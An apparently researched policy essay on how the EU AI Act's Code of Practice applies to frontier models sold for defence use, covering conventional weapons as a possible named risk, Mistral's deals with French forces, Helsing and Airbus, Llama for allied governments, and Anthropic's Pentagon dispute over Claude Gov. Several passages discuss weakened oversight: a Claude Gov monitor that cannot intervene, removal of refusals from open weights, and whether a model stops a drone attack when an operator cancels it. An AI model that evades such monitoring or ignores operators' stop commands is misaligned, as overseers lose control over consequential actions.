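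The published frameworks are the best argument for adding conventional weapons to the Code's named risks. The Code leaves each provider to decide whether such weapons matter, and there is little public sign that providers have considered the question. If the Code named these weapons, every signatory would have to define risk tiers for them and test its models against those tiers.

Relying on providers' judgement is also less attractive when they are relaxing their own rules. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covers the Future of Life Institute's index, reports that the largest companies weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

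The models are improving in ways that could help people who build weapons. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Its tests had shown significant advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software largely by itself. The announcement was about hacking, but a drone's guidance system is also software, so a model that gets better at writing and debugging code will probably become more useful to someone building an armed drone, though only a test could show how much.

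A shared category would also make results easier to compare. When METR wrote its tier for chemical and biological weapons, it noted that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken precautions because their models might have reached a similar level. It then presumed that any model with similar scores on biological benchmarks had reached that level too. METR could do this because several companies had measured much the same thing. If one company tested its model on guidance software for conventional weapons and another tested knowledge of explosives, the AI Office could not tell which model was more dangerous.

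But naming a risk does not guarantee that companies can measure it. Harmful manipulation has been on the Code's list since July 2025, and OpenAI still calls its approach to it exploratory. Its public framework has a heading for manipulation tiers but does not define any. OpenAI believes monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing beforehand. The same could happen if the Code named conventional weapons as a fifth risk.

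### Objections to naming conventional weapons

Naming conventional weapons as a risk would require a developer to test its own model, and would not regulate what an army does. Governments might still object that defence is a national responsibility, but the Code already works this way for nuclear weapons and attacks on power grids, which are also matters of state. The objection is stronger for safeguards. If every signatory had to reduce its model's help with missiles, the model a ministry had bought might refuse to work on them. The drafters could avoid this by limiting the new entry to help for non-state groups. They could also rely on a safeguard the Code already recognises, giving full access only to vetted customers.

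The objection that the harm may not be specific to frontier models is harder to answer. The European Commission maintains that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. A risk that does not meet the Act's definition therefore does not belong on the list, however serious it is. Supporters of adding a fifth risk would have to show that the most advanced models help people with conventional weapons clearly more than older models do.

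The choice of baseline could determine an assessment's result. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Many models now far behind the frontier would look helpful compared with those tools. The legal definition calls for a more recent baseline. Supporters of naming conventional weapons also face a circular problem, because companies mostly test for the risks that the Code names, while the Code's drafters preferred risks that someone had already shown how to test.

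Another objection is that ordinary weapons knowledge is widely available. This is persuasive for simple explosives, but less so for armed drones, where a model could help most with engineering problems. A framework can also allow for public knowledge, as OpenAI's does by reserving its lowest CBRN tier for models that add little to what a search engine finds. A scale for conventional weapons could start with a similar tier, which would include models that only repeat old manuals.

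The test results could also be dangerous, because a table showing which model gives the best advice on missile guidance could help people trying to build missiles. However, signatories already send sensitive details to the AI Office and can leave them out of public summaries, and the Code accepts harmless stand-in tasks. Some tests would still need government help. OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows that a company can keep a risk in its framework without being able to study it fully, but this may achieve little. The company promises more research on threats and more talks with national security officials, but reports no nuclear tier. Conventional weapons should often be easier to test than nuclear ones, because many of the relevant skills, such as writing control software, are not secret.

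The last objection is that the drafters wanted a short list. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Those providers can probably afford one more set of tests. The bigger problem is that other risks have a better claim to be added. Recital 110 of the Act mentions disruptions of critical sectors and negative effects on democratic processes. Uuk and colleagues included both in their survey, along with two other risks from the recital, CBRN and harmful bias and discrimination. Civil society groups that had wanted discrimination on the Code's list could fairly ask why conventional weapons should come first.

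An entry for all conventional weapons would be hard to justify. A narrower entry could cover models that help small groups carry out large-scale attacks with drones, missiles or explosives. It would not cover armies' own work, and it could copy the structure of the CBRN definition. Adding it to the list would require evidence that frontier models make such attacks clearly easier.

### How the list could change

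Article 56(8) of the Act tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may also facilitate formal updates in response to new technology, changes in the risk landscape or experience with the rules. If the two years run from the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, the first review is due by July 2027, though it does not have to lead to an update.

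The drafters included recommendations on reviewing the Code in an appendix to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs proposed letting emergency updates take effect immediately in very rare cases. They also asked for a foresight unit in the AI Office, because they had found that it was "nobody's job" to study the frontier of AI development and its implications for the Office. The FAQ mentions only that the AI Office may propose a streamlined process. If someone used a model to prepare a major drone attack, the AI Office would have no published emergency procedure for changing the list.

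An update would not bind the signatories automatically. The European Commission will share the new text with them and invite them to sign it, and a signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time. If a company left the Code to avoid a fifth named risk, the Commission would expect it to explain how its own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. That comparison would show if the company had no weapons assessment.

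The FAQ does not explain what would happen to a signatory that kept to the old version. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, notes in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission can reassess whether the Code is adequate. In principle, the Commission could therefore stop accepting the old text as sufficient.

Guidance from the AI Office would be quicker, because it needs no signatures. The Code's recital on interpretation commits signatories to reading the Safety and Security chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office could explain, for example, that "other such weapon acquisition" capabilities include help with long-range drones, or describe a suitable comparison with older models. But guidance could not add conventional weapons to the Code's list of named risks. Signatories would also have to consider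 a public warning from the scientific panel, and such a warning would give the AI Office a reason to propose an update to the Code.

Harmonised standards could eventually matter more than the Code, because only they bring a legal presumption of conformity. If a standard included a test for conventional weapons, companies would have a strong reason to run that test. But if it adopted the Code's four risks as a complete list, a provider could rely on the presumption without ever considering drones or missiles.

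The AI Office took steps to implement the Code in 2026, but they did not concern the list. It chairs a taskforce of signatories, which it set up to make application of the Code more consistent before enforcement began in August, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes the 17 July meeting and does not mention any new category of risk. Participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a company to go ahead with a more capable model because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe ones. The AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

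At the same meeting, the AI Office presented ways of studying how people use a model after release. A developer using them might find customers asking for help with armed drones, which is the kind of evidence a review of the list would need.

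## Test cases in Europe

Four questions help to work out what a defence deal means for a developer's duties:

1. Is the model on the EU market? If so, its provider has duties under Chapter V.
2. Is the defence use exclusive? This decides whether the AI Act covers the product built on the model. It should not change the duties for a model that civilians can also buy.
3. Who is the provider after any modification? The original developer answers for its own changes and for those that others make on its behalf. Anyone else becomes a provider only above the one-third mark, and only by placing the result on the market.
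4. Which risks must the provider assess because of the deal? This matters only for systemic-risk models. Their providers must assess the four named risks with or without a defence customer, but a deal can change the tools, users and safeguards they have to consider.

### Mistral and the French armed forces

The French armed forces ministry's cooperation with the Paris developer Mistral AI began with a memorandum of understanding, which Mistral's chief scientist signed with the ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, on 4 March 2025. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the memorandum covered research on multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), robotics, automation and models embedded in equipment. It also provided for turning some of this research into products for French defence.

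Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that France's armed forces ministry then notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025, without disclosing its value. A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, so it does not show what the ministry has bought. According to Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service can use the agreement. The models run on French infrastructure, and Mistral fine-tunes them on defence data. DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026) adds that the ministry gets access to Mistral's scientists and engineers.

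Army Recognition expects uses such as translating manuals and searching maintenance records, but calls this an inference. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, gives more direct evidence. The uses it describes include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and steering Pendragon, a robotic unit.

Mistral sells its models to the public, so they are on the EU market even when copies are installed on the ministry's servers. A new model that Mistral pre-trained for the ministry alone would be a harder case. The research on embedded models could lead to such a model, but neither partner has announced one.

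A tool that plans naval missions serves an exclusively military purpose, but the agreement as a whole does not. The hydrographic service makes charts for merchant ships, ONERA works on civil aircraft, and the Atomic Energy Commission researches civil nuclear power. If the hydrographic service used a Mistral assistant to prepare those charts, the military exclusion would not cover that use, although the Act would probably require little of the assistant.

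Because Mistral does the fine-tuning, its defence versions probably remain part of its existing models, however little compute the fine-tuning uses. Mistral therefore has to include them in its documentation and its public summary of training data. The summary could be awkward for both Mistral and the ministry. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for identifying its main public datasets, and the ministry will not want to describe its own data. Since the Act asks only for a "sufficiently detailed" summary, a general reference to data from public-sector customers may be enough. If the ministry's staff instead fine-tuned a copy on Asgard, the ministry's classified supercomputer, nobody would have a provider's duties for the result.

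The agreement would matter for the risk assessment if Mistral supplied a systemic-risk model. Pendragon would be a reason to test whether the model stops a robot when an operator tells it to. The Atomic Energy Commission designs France's nuclear warheads, but Marchandon does not specify which of its departments will use the models. Mistral would have to assess nuclear risks whoever its customers were, but it would also need to explain why giving the commission access was safe.

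Marchandon and Army Recognition describe the models only in general terms. Neither reports whether the defence versions refuse fewer requests, or whether the ministry has to tell Mistral about malfunctions. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether Mistral can monitor its own model.

### Whether Mistral's largest models pose systemic risk

Mistral launched Large 4, its largest model, on 6 October 2026. The model has a trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token, and Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Its predecessor, Large 3, came out in December 2025 and was trained on 3,000 older chips. Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters for each token, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*.

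These figures allow two rough estimates of what it would take to reach 10^25 FLOP. One applies the Commission's rule of thumb to the active parameters. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak.

| Model | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 41 trillion | About 100 days |
| Large 4 | 34 trillion | About 30 days |

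Large 4 probably passed the threshold, since developers often train their flagship models for more than a month. The three weeks of reinforcement learning that Mistral added after the preview also count towards the total. For Large 3, the chances are closer to even. Either a notification from Mistral to the Commission or an entry in the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish would settle the matter.

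Mistral could argue that Large 4, even above the threshold, falls short of the most advanced models. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. But Mistral reports that the preview version of Large 4 ranked among the world's top five on an independent index of cybersecurity skills. The preview scored 82%, more than any other model, on a test of reproducing and patching a real vulnerability. Mistral could reply that some leading closed models scored near zero on that test because they refused to do it, so the result would be weak evidence that Large 4 matches them.

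The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter might support Mistral's position. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that the threshold "may have been appropriate when the Act passed", when few models exceeded it, but doubted it would remain so.

Mistral signed the whole Code, so it must have a safety framework and send the AI Office a Model Report if Large 4 is a systemic-risk model. It does not appear to have published a framework, so outsiders cannot check what it contains about weapons.

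The release of Large 4 makes cyber offence the most pressing of the named risks. Before publishing the weights at the end of October, Mistral let "state authorities" test "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". It did not identify the authorities in that passage, so they may or may not have included the French forces. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

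Mistral reports that the released version of Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average. This is weak evidence of what a hostile cyber command could do with the model, because anyone who has the weights can try to remove the refusals, as EdgeRunner AI did with a smaller model. A sound assessment would test Large 4 without its refusals, and the version for state authorities gave Mistral a good starting point for such a test.

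### Mistral and Helsing

Helsing is a German defence company whose products include strike drones deployed in Ukraine and electronic warfare for the Eurofighter jet. On 10 February 2025, it announced a partnership with Mistral to develop vision-language-action models (Helsing, 2025). These models take in camera images and instructions in words and output actions, such as turning a drone. The companies want defence equipment to interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operators.

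Ukrainska Pravda's *European AI startups Mistral and Helsing sign a defense cooperation agreement* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that the two companies share investors and did not disclose the agreement's financial terms. Mistral's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026) shows that Mistral was still presenting the partnership to customers in April 2026. Helsing did not name a specific model, weapon or buyer for the joint work in its announcement.

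The weapons are the easy part of the legal analysis. A system that steers a strike drone serves only military purposes, so the Act does not cover it. The status of the model inside depends on who built it and how:

- If Mistral trained one of its released models further, the result is part of that model, and Mistral is the provider.
- If Helsing adapted a Mistral model on its own account, it would almost certainly stay below the one-third mark, and nobody would have a provider's duties for the adapted version.
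- If the two companies pre-trained a new model together, the Commission's guidelines suggest that whoever coordinated the project would usually be the provider. This model would probably have only military customers, so a court might not apply Chapter V to it at all.

A joint project can be hard to fit into these categories because engineers from both companies may work on the same model. The contract would probably show who was acting for whom, but it is not public.

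The new model may not be general-purpose either, because a model that outputs only steering commands would not meet the Commission's indicative test. However, Helsing wants equipment that can "communicate naturally with operators". A model that does this generates language, which would support classifying it as general-purpose.

If the partners used a Mistral model that poses systemic risk, Mistral would know that a customer might connect the model to a drone. To assess the risk of loss of control, Mistral should test the model with simulated flight controls, for example to see whether it breaks off an attack when the operator cancels it. Mistral would also find it hard to leave the control of physical systems out of its search for other risks. Helsing's drones would not be a systemic risk for that reason alone, since the model may add little to what an established arms maker can already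 do.

### Airbus and the Arcadia programme

Mistral's May 2026 agreement with Airbus covers commercial aircraft, helicopters, defence and space. It includes confidential and military applications, and ranges from the first designs to onboard functions. La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that the two companies extended their cooperation to cybersecurity in November.

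Whether a system is exclusively military has to be judged product by product. Airbus sells the H145 helicopter to air ambulance services and a military version of it to armies. If it built a maintenance assistant on a Mistral model and supplied it to both, the assistant would be a dual-use system, and Airbus would have to make it comply with the Act. A mission planner sold only with the military version would be outside the Act. Airbus also mentions "made-to-measure support" from Mistral's experts. If those experts fine-tune the models, Mistral probably keeps the duties for the fine-tuned versions, including those used in military products. Airbus does not say which models are involved or what work each company's staff will do.

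An EU-funded command system built on a Mistral model would have been another useful test. France sought European money for Arcadia, a military command and control programme involving Mistral, Thales and Safran. According to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026), the bid failed, at least for now, because the project seemed too French.

EU funding would have made little legal difference, because the military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who pays for it. But it could have affected the risk assessment if several European armies had adopted Arcadia and come to rely on the same model.

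### Llama for allied governments

Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in late 2024, and then to those of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, it extended the offer to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions, as Meta's chief global affairs officer announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025).

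Governments can download Llama, fine-tune it on their own secret data and run it on classified networks or on devices in the field. Kaplan lists 19 companies that will help deliver products based on Llama, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI. The announcement is an offer, not a contract. It names no European ministry that had accepted, and does not specify which Llama models it covers.

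Llama 3.1, which handles only text, is plainly on the EU market. According to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, Meta made it available to EU users in 2024 but decided to withhold future multimodal models because of EU privacy law. The licences for the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 therefore exclude companies based in the EU, but they let Europeans use products that contain those models. These licences hardly meet the Commission's requirement of a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion of the Union, so the multimodal models are probably on the market too.

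If Meta placed these models on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A new military customer does not change that deadline, because only the first supply counts. If Meta instead claimed that it had kept the multimodal models out of Europe, supplying one to a German ministry in the autumn of 2025 could count as the first supply in the Union. Meta would then lose the extra two years and would have to argue that a model with only military customers is exempt. Mistral has no such transition period for Large 3 and Large 4, which it released after 2 August 2025.

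The offer to EU institutions covers bodies whose work is mostly civilian, so their use of Llama would often fall within the Act. The Act would exclude defence planning by NATO staff, because the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity. But NATO could not rely on the Treaty's protection of national security if the AI Office restricted the model, since that protection belongs to the Member States.

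Contractors and governments will do most of the work of adapting models for military use. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. To become a provider, a contractor modifying that model would have to use almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original amount and far more than any documented military fine-tune has used. Meta will therefore have a provider's duties for Llama itself, but in most cases nobody will have them for the adapted versions.

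From August 2027, Meta must also assess the systemic risks of that largest model and show the Commission, without relying on the Code, that its assessment is adequate. Article 55 gives this duty to the model's provider. Kaplan writes that countries are responsible for using AI lawfully and ethically in national security, which is reasonable as a statement about the use of force but does not move the duty to assess the model from Meta to those countries. Meta has advertised Llama as a model that governments can fine-tune on secret data, so its assessment should cover such fine-tuning. It could ask its 19 partners what they have changed, although Kaplan does not mention any obligation to report back.

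### Open-weight licences and military use

A model with public weights is not necessarily open-source under the Act, so its provider may not qualify for the open-source exemption from some Chapter V duties.

According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or restricts use above a certain number of users. A free and open-source licence may contain safety terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

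Llama's licence probably fails this test regardless of its military terms, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. The military terms are a further problem because Meta's usage policy ordinarily forbids military uses, but Meta has lifted that limit for selected governments. A ban for everyone might pass as a safety measure, but it looks disproportionate because it would also stop an army from using Llama for its payroll.

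A ban with exceptions for some states is harder to defend. Kaplan's list included France, Germany and Italy but not Poland or Spain, and Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". Meta could say that it chose states it trusts to use AI responsibly. Kaplan cites an international declaration on responsible military AI but notes that many US allies have committed to it, so it cannot explain the list on its own.

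The largest Llama 3.1 model would not qualify for the exemption under any licence, because it is above the systemic-risk threshold. The licence matters for smaller versions, which are also easier to run on equipment in the field. By the Commission's rule of thumb, the version with 70 billion parameters took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the threshold.

The Decoder reports that Mistral Large 3 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people can use a model for. The model should therefore qualify for the open-source exemption if it does not pose systemic risk and Mistral publishes the required information. But the licence also allows a hostile army to use it.

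The Commission's rule thus gives a provider that wants the exemption a reason to drop all its military restrictions, even where vetting customers would be the better safeguard. A narrower clause might also be acceptable, such as a licence term forbidding every state to use the model in weapons that choose targets without human approval. This would treat all armies alike, but the provider could hardly check whether an army was obeying it on a classified network.

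## Test cases in the United States

American developers sell versions of the same models to the US armed forces and to customers in Europe. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The AI Act does not regulate how the US military uses those models. But the developer has to assess the model it sells in Europe, and the assessment should cover the defence version if the consequences could reach the EU.

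Anthropic's case is the best documented, because its dispute with the Pentagon ended up in two courts.

### The government version of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. In November of that year, Anthropic announced that it would work with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which makes data software for governments, to supply Claude to these agencies. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a dedicated set of models, since March 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

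Claude Gov has weaker safeguards than the commercial Claude. On the commercial model, Anthropic runs software that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes stop it. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives prompts a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic never sees the scores. The usage policy is also looser. By January 2026, it allowed the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

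Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that prohibition. Once Claude runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

### The dispute over two uses

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

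Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Constantin reports that Anthropic refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits the kind of domestic surveillance the company wanted to rule out.

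The department saw Anthropic's restrictions as a claim to control operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

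On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, the department would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

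### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the California court dealt with the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the federal appeals court in Washington dealt with the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August 2026. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

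The Washington court, by contrast, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September, after refusing to suspend it in April (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Lin found that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model, but a model that refused a request in the middle of an operation could cause similar trouble.

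According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this panel too, one designation is void and the other stands.

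The department moved its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. By 10 September, it had moved about 90% of that work and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Michael told reporters. However, the government never broke with Anthropic completely. Lin noted that officials were still discussing Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

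### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, reports that "by multiple accounts" Claude was still the main AI tool of US Central Command. Claude ran inside Maven, Palantir's military platform, where staff used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The article adds that Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems for the military to remove at once.

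The US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It also describes a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

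Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. The public evidence therefore does not show that Claude contributed to the deaths. Amodei's answer is also what one would expect from a developer that cannot see its customer's prompts.

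### The four questions applied to Claude

Anthropic sells Claude to the public in Europe, so the model is on the EU market. The American designation does not change this. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covers only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Claude Gov has probably never reached the EU market as a separate product. That matters little if Anthropic developed it from the same pre-training run as a commercial Claude, because the European Commission would then treat both as one model. Lin described Claude Gov as "specially tailored", which suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic further trained an existing model.

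The AI Act does not cover the Pentagon's tools, because they are military and because the department uses them outside the Union. But Claude Gov is not exclusively military. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply it to all three branches of the US government, including civilian agencies. If a European government bought a similar package for its army and its tax office, the Act would cover the tax office's use.

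Anthropic remains the provider of Claude, including Claude Gov. Palantir connects Claude to Maven, but connecting a model to other software does not modify it. Even if Palantir had fine-tuned Claude, the compute used would almost certainly have been far below the one-third threshold.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has placed Mythos on the EU market. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, and it later extended access to government bodies. If any of those partners received the model in the EU, Anthropic placed it on the market there. If they were all American, Anthropic could argue that it had not, at least until it sold a model from the same pre-training run in the EU.

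### What "at Union level" means for use abroad

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks at Union level". "At Union level" describes the risks, and the provision covers risks from a model's "use" without limiting where that use takes place. The wording therefore does not support ignoring whatever the US military does outside Europe. If location decided the matter, a provider could also ignore a terrorist group on another continent that was using its model to prepare an attack on Rotterdam.

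The provider has to assess only harms whose effects reach the Union market. A targeting error in Iran would rarely have such effects. A war can raise European energy prices, but the provider would have to consider this only if its model made such a war, or its spread, noticeably more likely.

Some American military uses could affect Europe more directly:

| Use or event | How it could reach the Union | Where it belongs in the assessment |
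|---|---|---|
| Offensive cyber operations | Malware spreads beyond its target | Cyber offence, a named risk |
| Surveillance of foreigners | The people under surveillance include Europeans | The open-ended search, under fundamental rights |
| Theft of a defence version | Criminals or a hostile state use a model with fewer safeguards | All the named risks, and the duty to protect the model |
| Maven or a similar system in NATO headquarters | Several European armies rely on one model | The open-ended search, under public security |

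The cyber risk is the easiest to show. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which several governments attributed to Russia's military, spread from Ukraine and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. An American cyber operation could spread beyond its target in the same way. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, so the company could hardly argue that such use was unforeseeable.

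Surveillance is a harder case. The restriction Anthropic defended protects Americans, and the company's policy expressly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence. Amodei's argument that AI changes what surveillance can do applies equally to people in the EU. EU institutions also have reason to care, since concerns about surveillance by US agencies led the Court of Justice in 2020 to strike down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. A signatory should therefore put the risk on its initial list. It may still conclude that the risk is not systemic, since a single agency's use does not spread through the value chain.

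The NATO example is partly real, because in 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven for its military command, whose headquarters are in Belgium. The accounts of the Iran war do not show whether NATO's version uses Claude. If it does, a fault in Claude could affect many Member States at once.

Article 3(49), which defines serious incidents, does not require the harm to occur in the Union. If Anthropic learned that a fault in Claude had contributed to the deaths at Minab, the literal wording would favour reporting it, and the same fault might exist in the version Europeans use. Anthropic could answer that the Act is not meant for investigating a foreign war. Its case against reporting would be stronger if the cause turned out to be old intelligence that officers had entered themselves.

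### "All lawful uses" and weaker safeguards

A company that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause gives up a usage ban, but the model's capabilities stay the same. Anthropic could not enforce its own ban against the Pentagon in any case.

The clause can still change three parts of the assessment: the foreseeable uses, the number of users and the developer's list of mitigations. A developer that has expressly permitted every lawful use cannot claim it did not expect customers to connect its model to weapons, and Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires it to test the model in the contexts it expects. The Pentagon's clause covered contractors and subcontractors, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal or misuse the model. The developer would also have to remove any ban that no longer exists from its list of mitigations.

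"Lawful" also means lawful under American law. The AI Act's ban on certain uses of live facial recognition, for example, does not bind a US agency in Texas. A developer therefore cannot rely on that word instead of its own judgement about risks to the EU.

Weaker technical safeguards matter more than the clause. Anthropic cannot use Claude Gov's monitor to find out whether users are attempting something dangerous, so it would have to rely on tests before delivery, the security of the department's networks and whatever the department chooses to report. The department's tests before deployment help, but Anthropic neither runs nor supervises them, and they measure how the model performs on tasks that resemble real use, not systemic risk in Europe.

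Civilian agencies can need exceptions too. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to enable suitable use. Lin does not say what the prompts were about. If they concerned dangerous pathogens, the exception would belong in the CBRN assessment even though the customer was a health agency.

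Whether a signatory has to report any of this depends on how much it changes the risks. A new contract clause alone probably does not require an update to the Model Report. A version without effective monitoring should appear there as one of the model's relevant versions. A developer would struggle to argue that a version that will help with offensive cyber operations has no bearing on the Union because it runs only on American networks.

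American secrecy law may prevent a developer from describing operations, but Anthropic could explain how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from the commercial model's without mentioning any operation, because the California court has already published the main differences.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, but the Washington court accepted that too many constraints can make a supplier a security risk. A developer can usually avoid this conflict by giving a less restricted version only to vetted military users. If the remaining risk to Europe were unacceptable, the Code would require further measures, even if the American customer objected.

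### OpenAI, Google and xAI

In December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril, an American maker of drones and defence systems, announced a partnership to defend against enemy drones, using models that would be trained on Anduril's data. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes with combat and administrative uses. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified use, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

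OpenAI announced that the classified agreement ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and that it would keep its own safety software running because the models would stay in the cloud. If the arrangement works as OpenAI described it, it gives the company more insight into military use than Anthropic had. Amodei disputed this in an internal memo, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The full contract would show who is closer to the truth, in particular whether OpenAI may stop a use that it considers forbidden but the department considers lawful.

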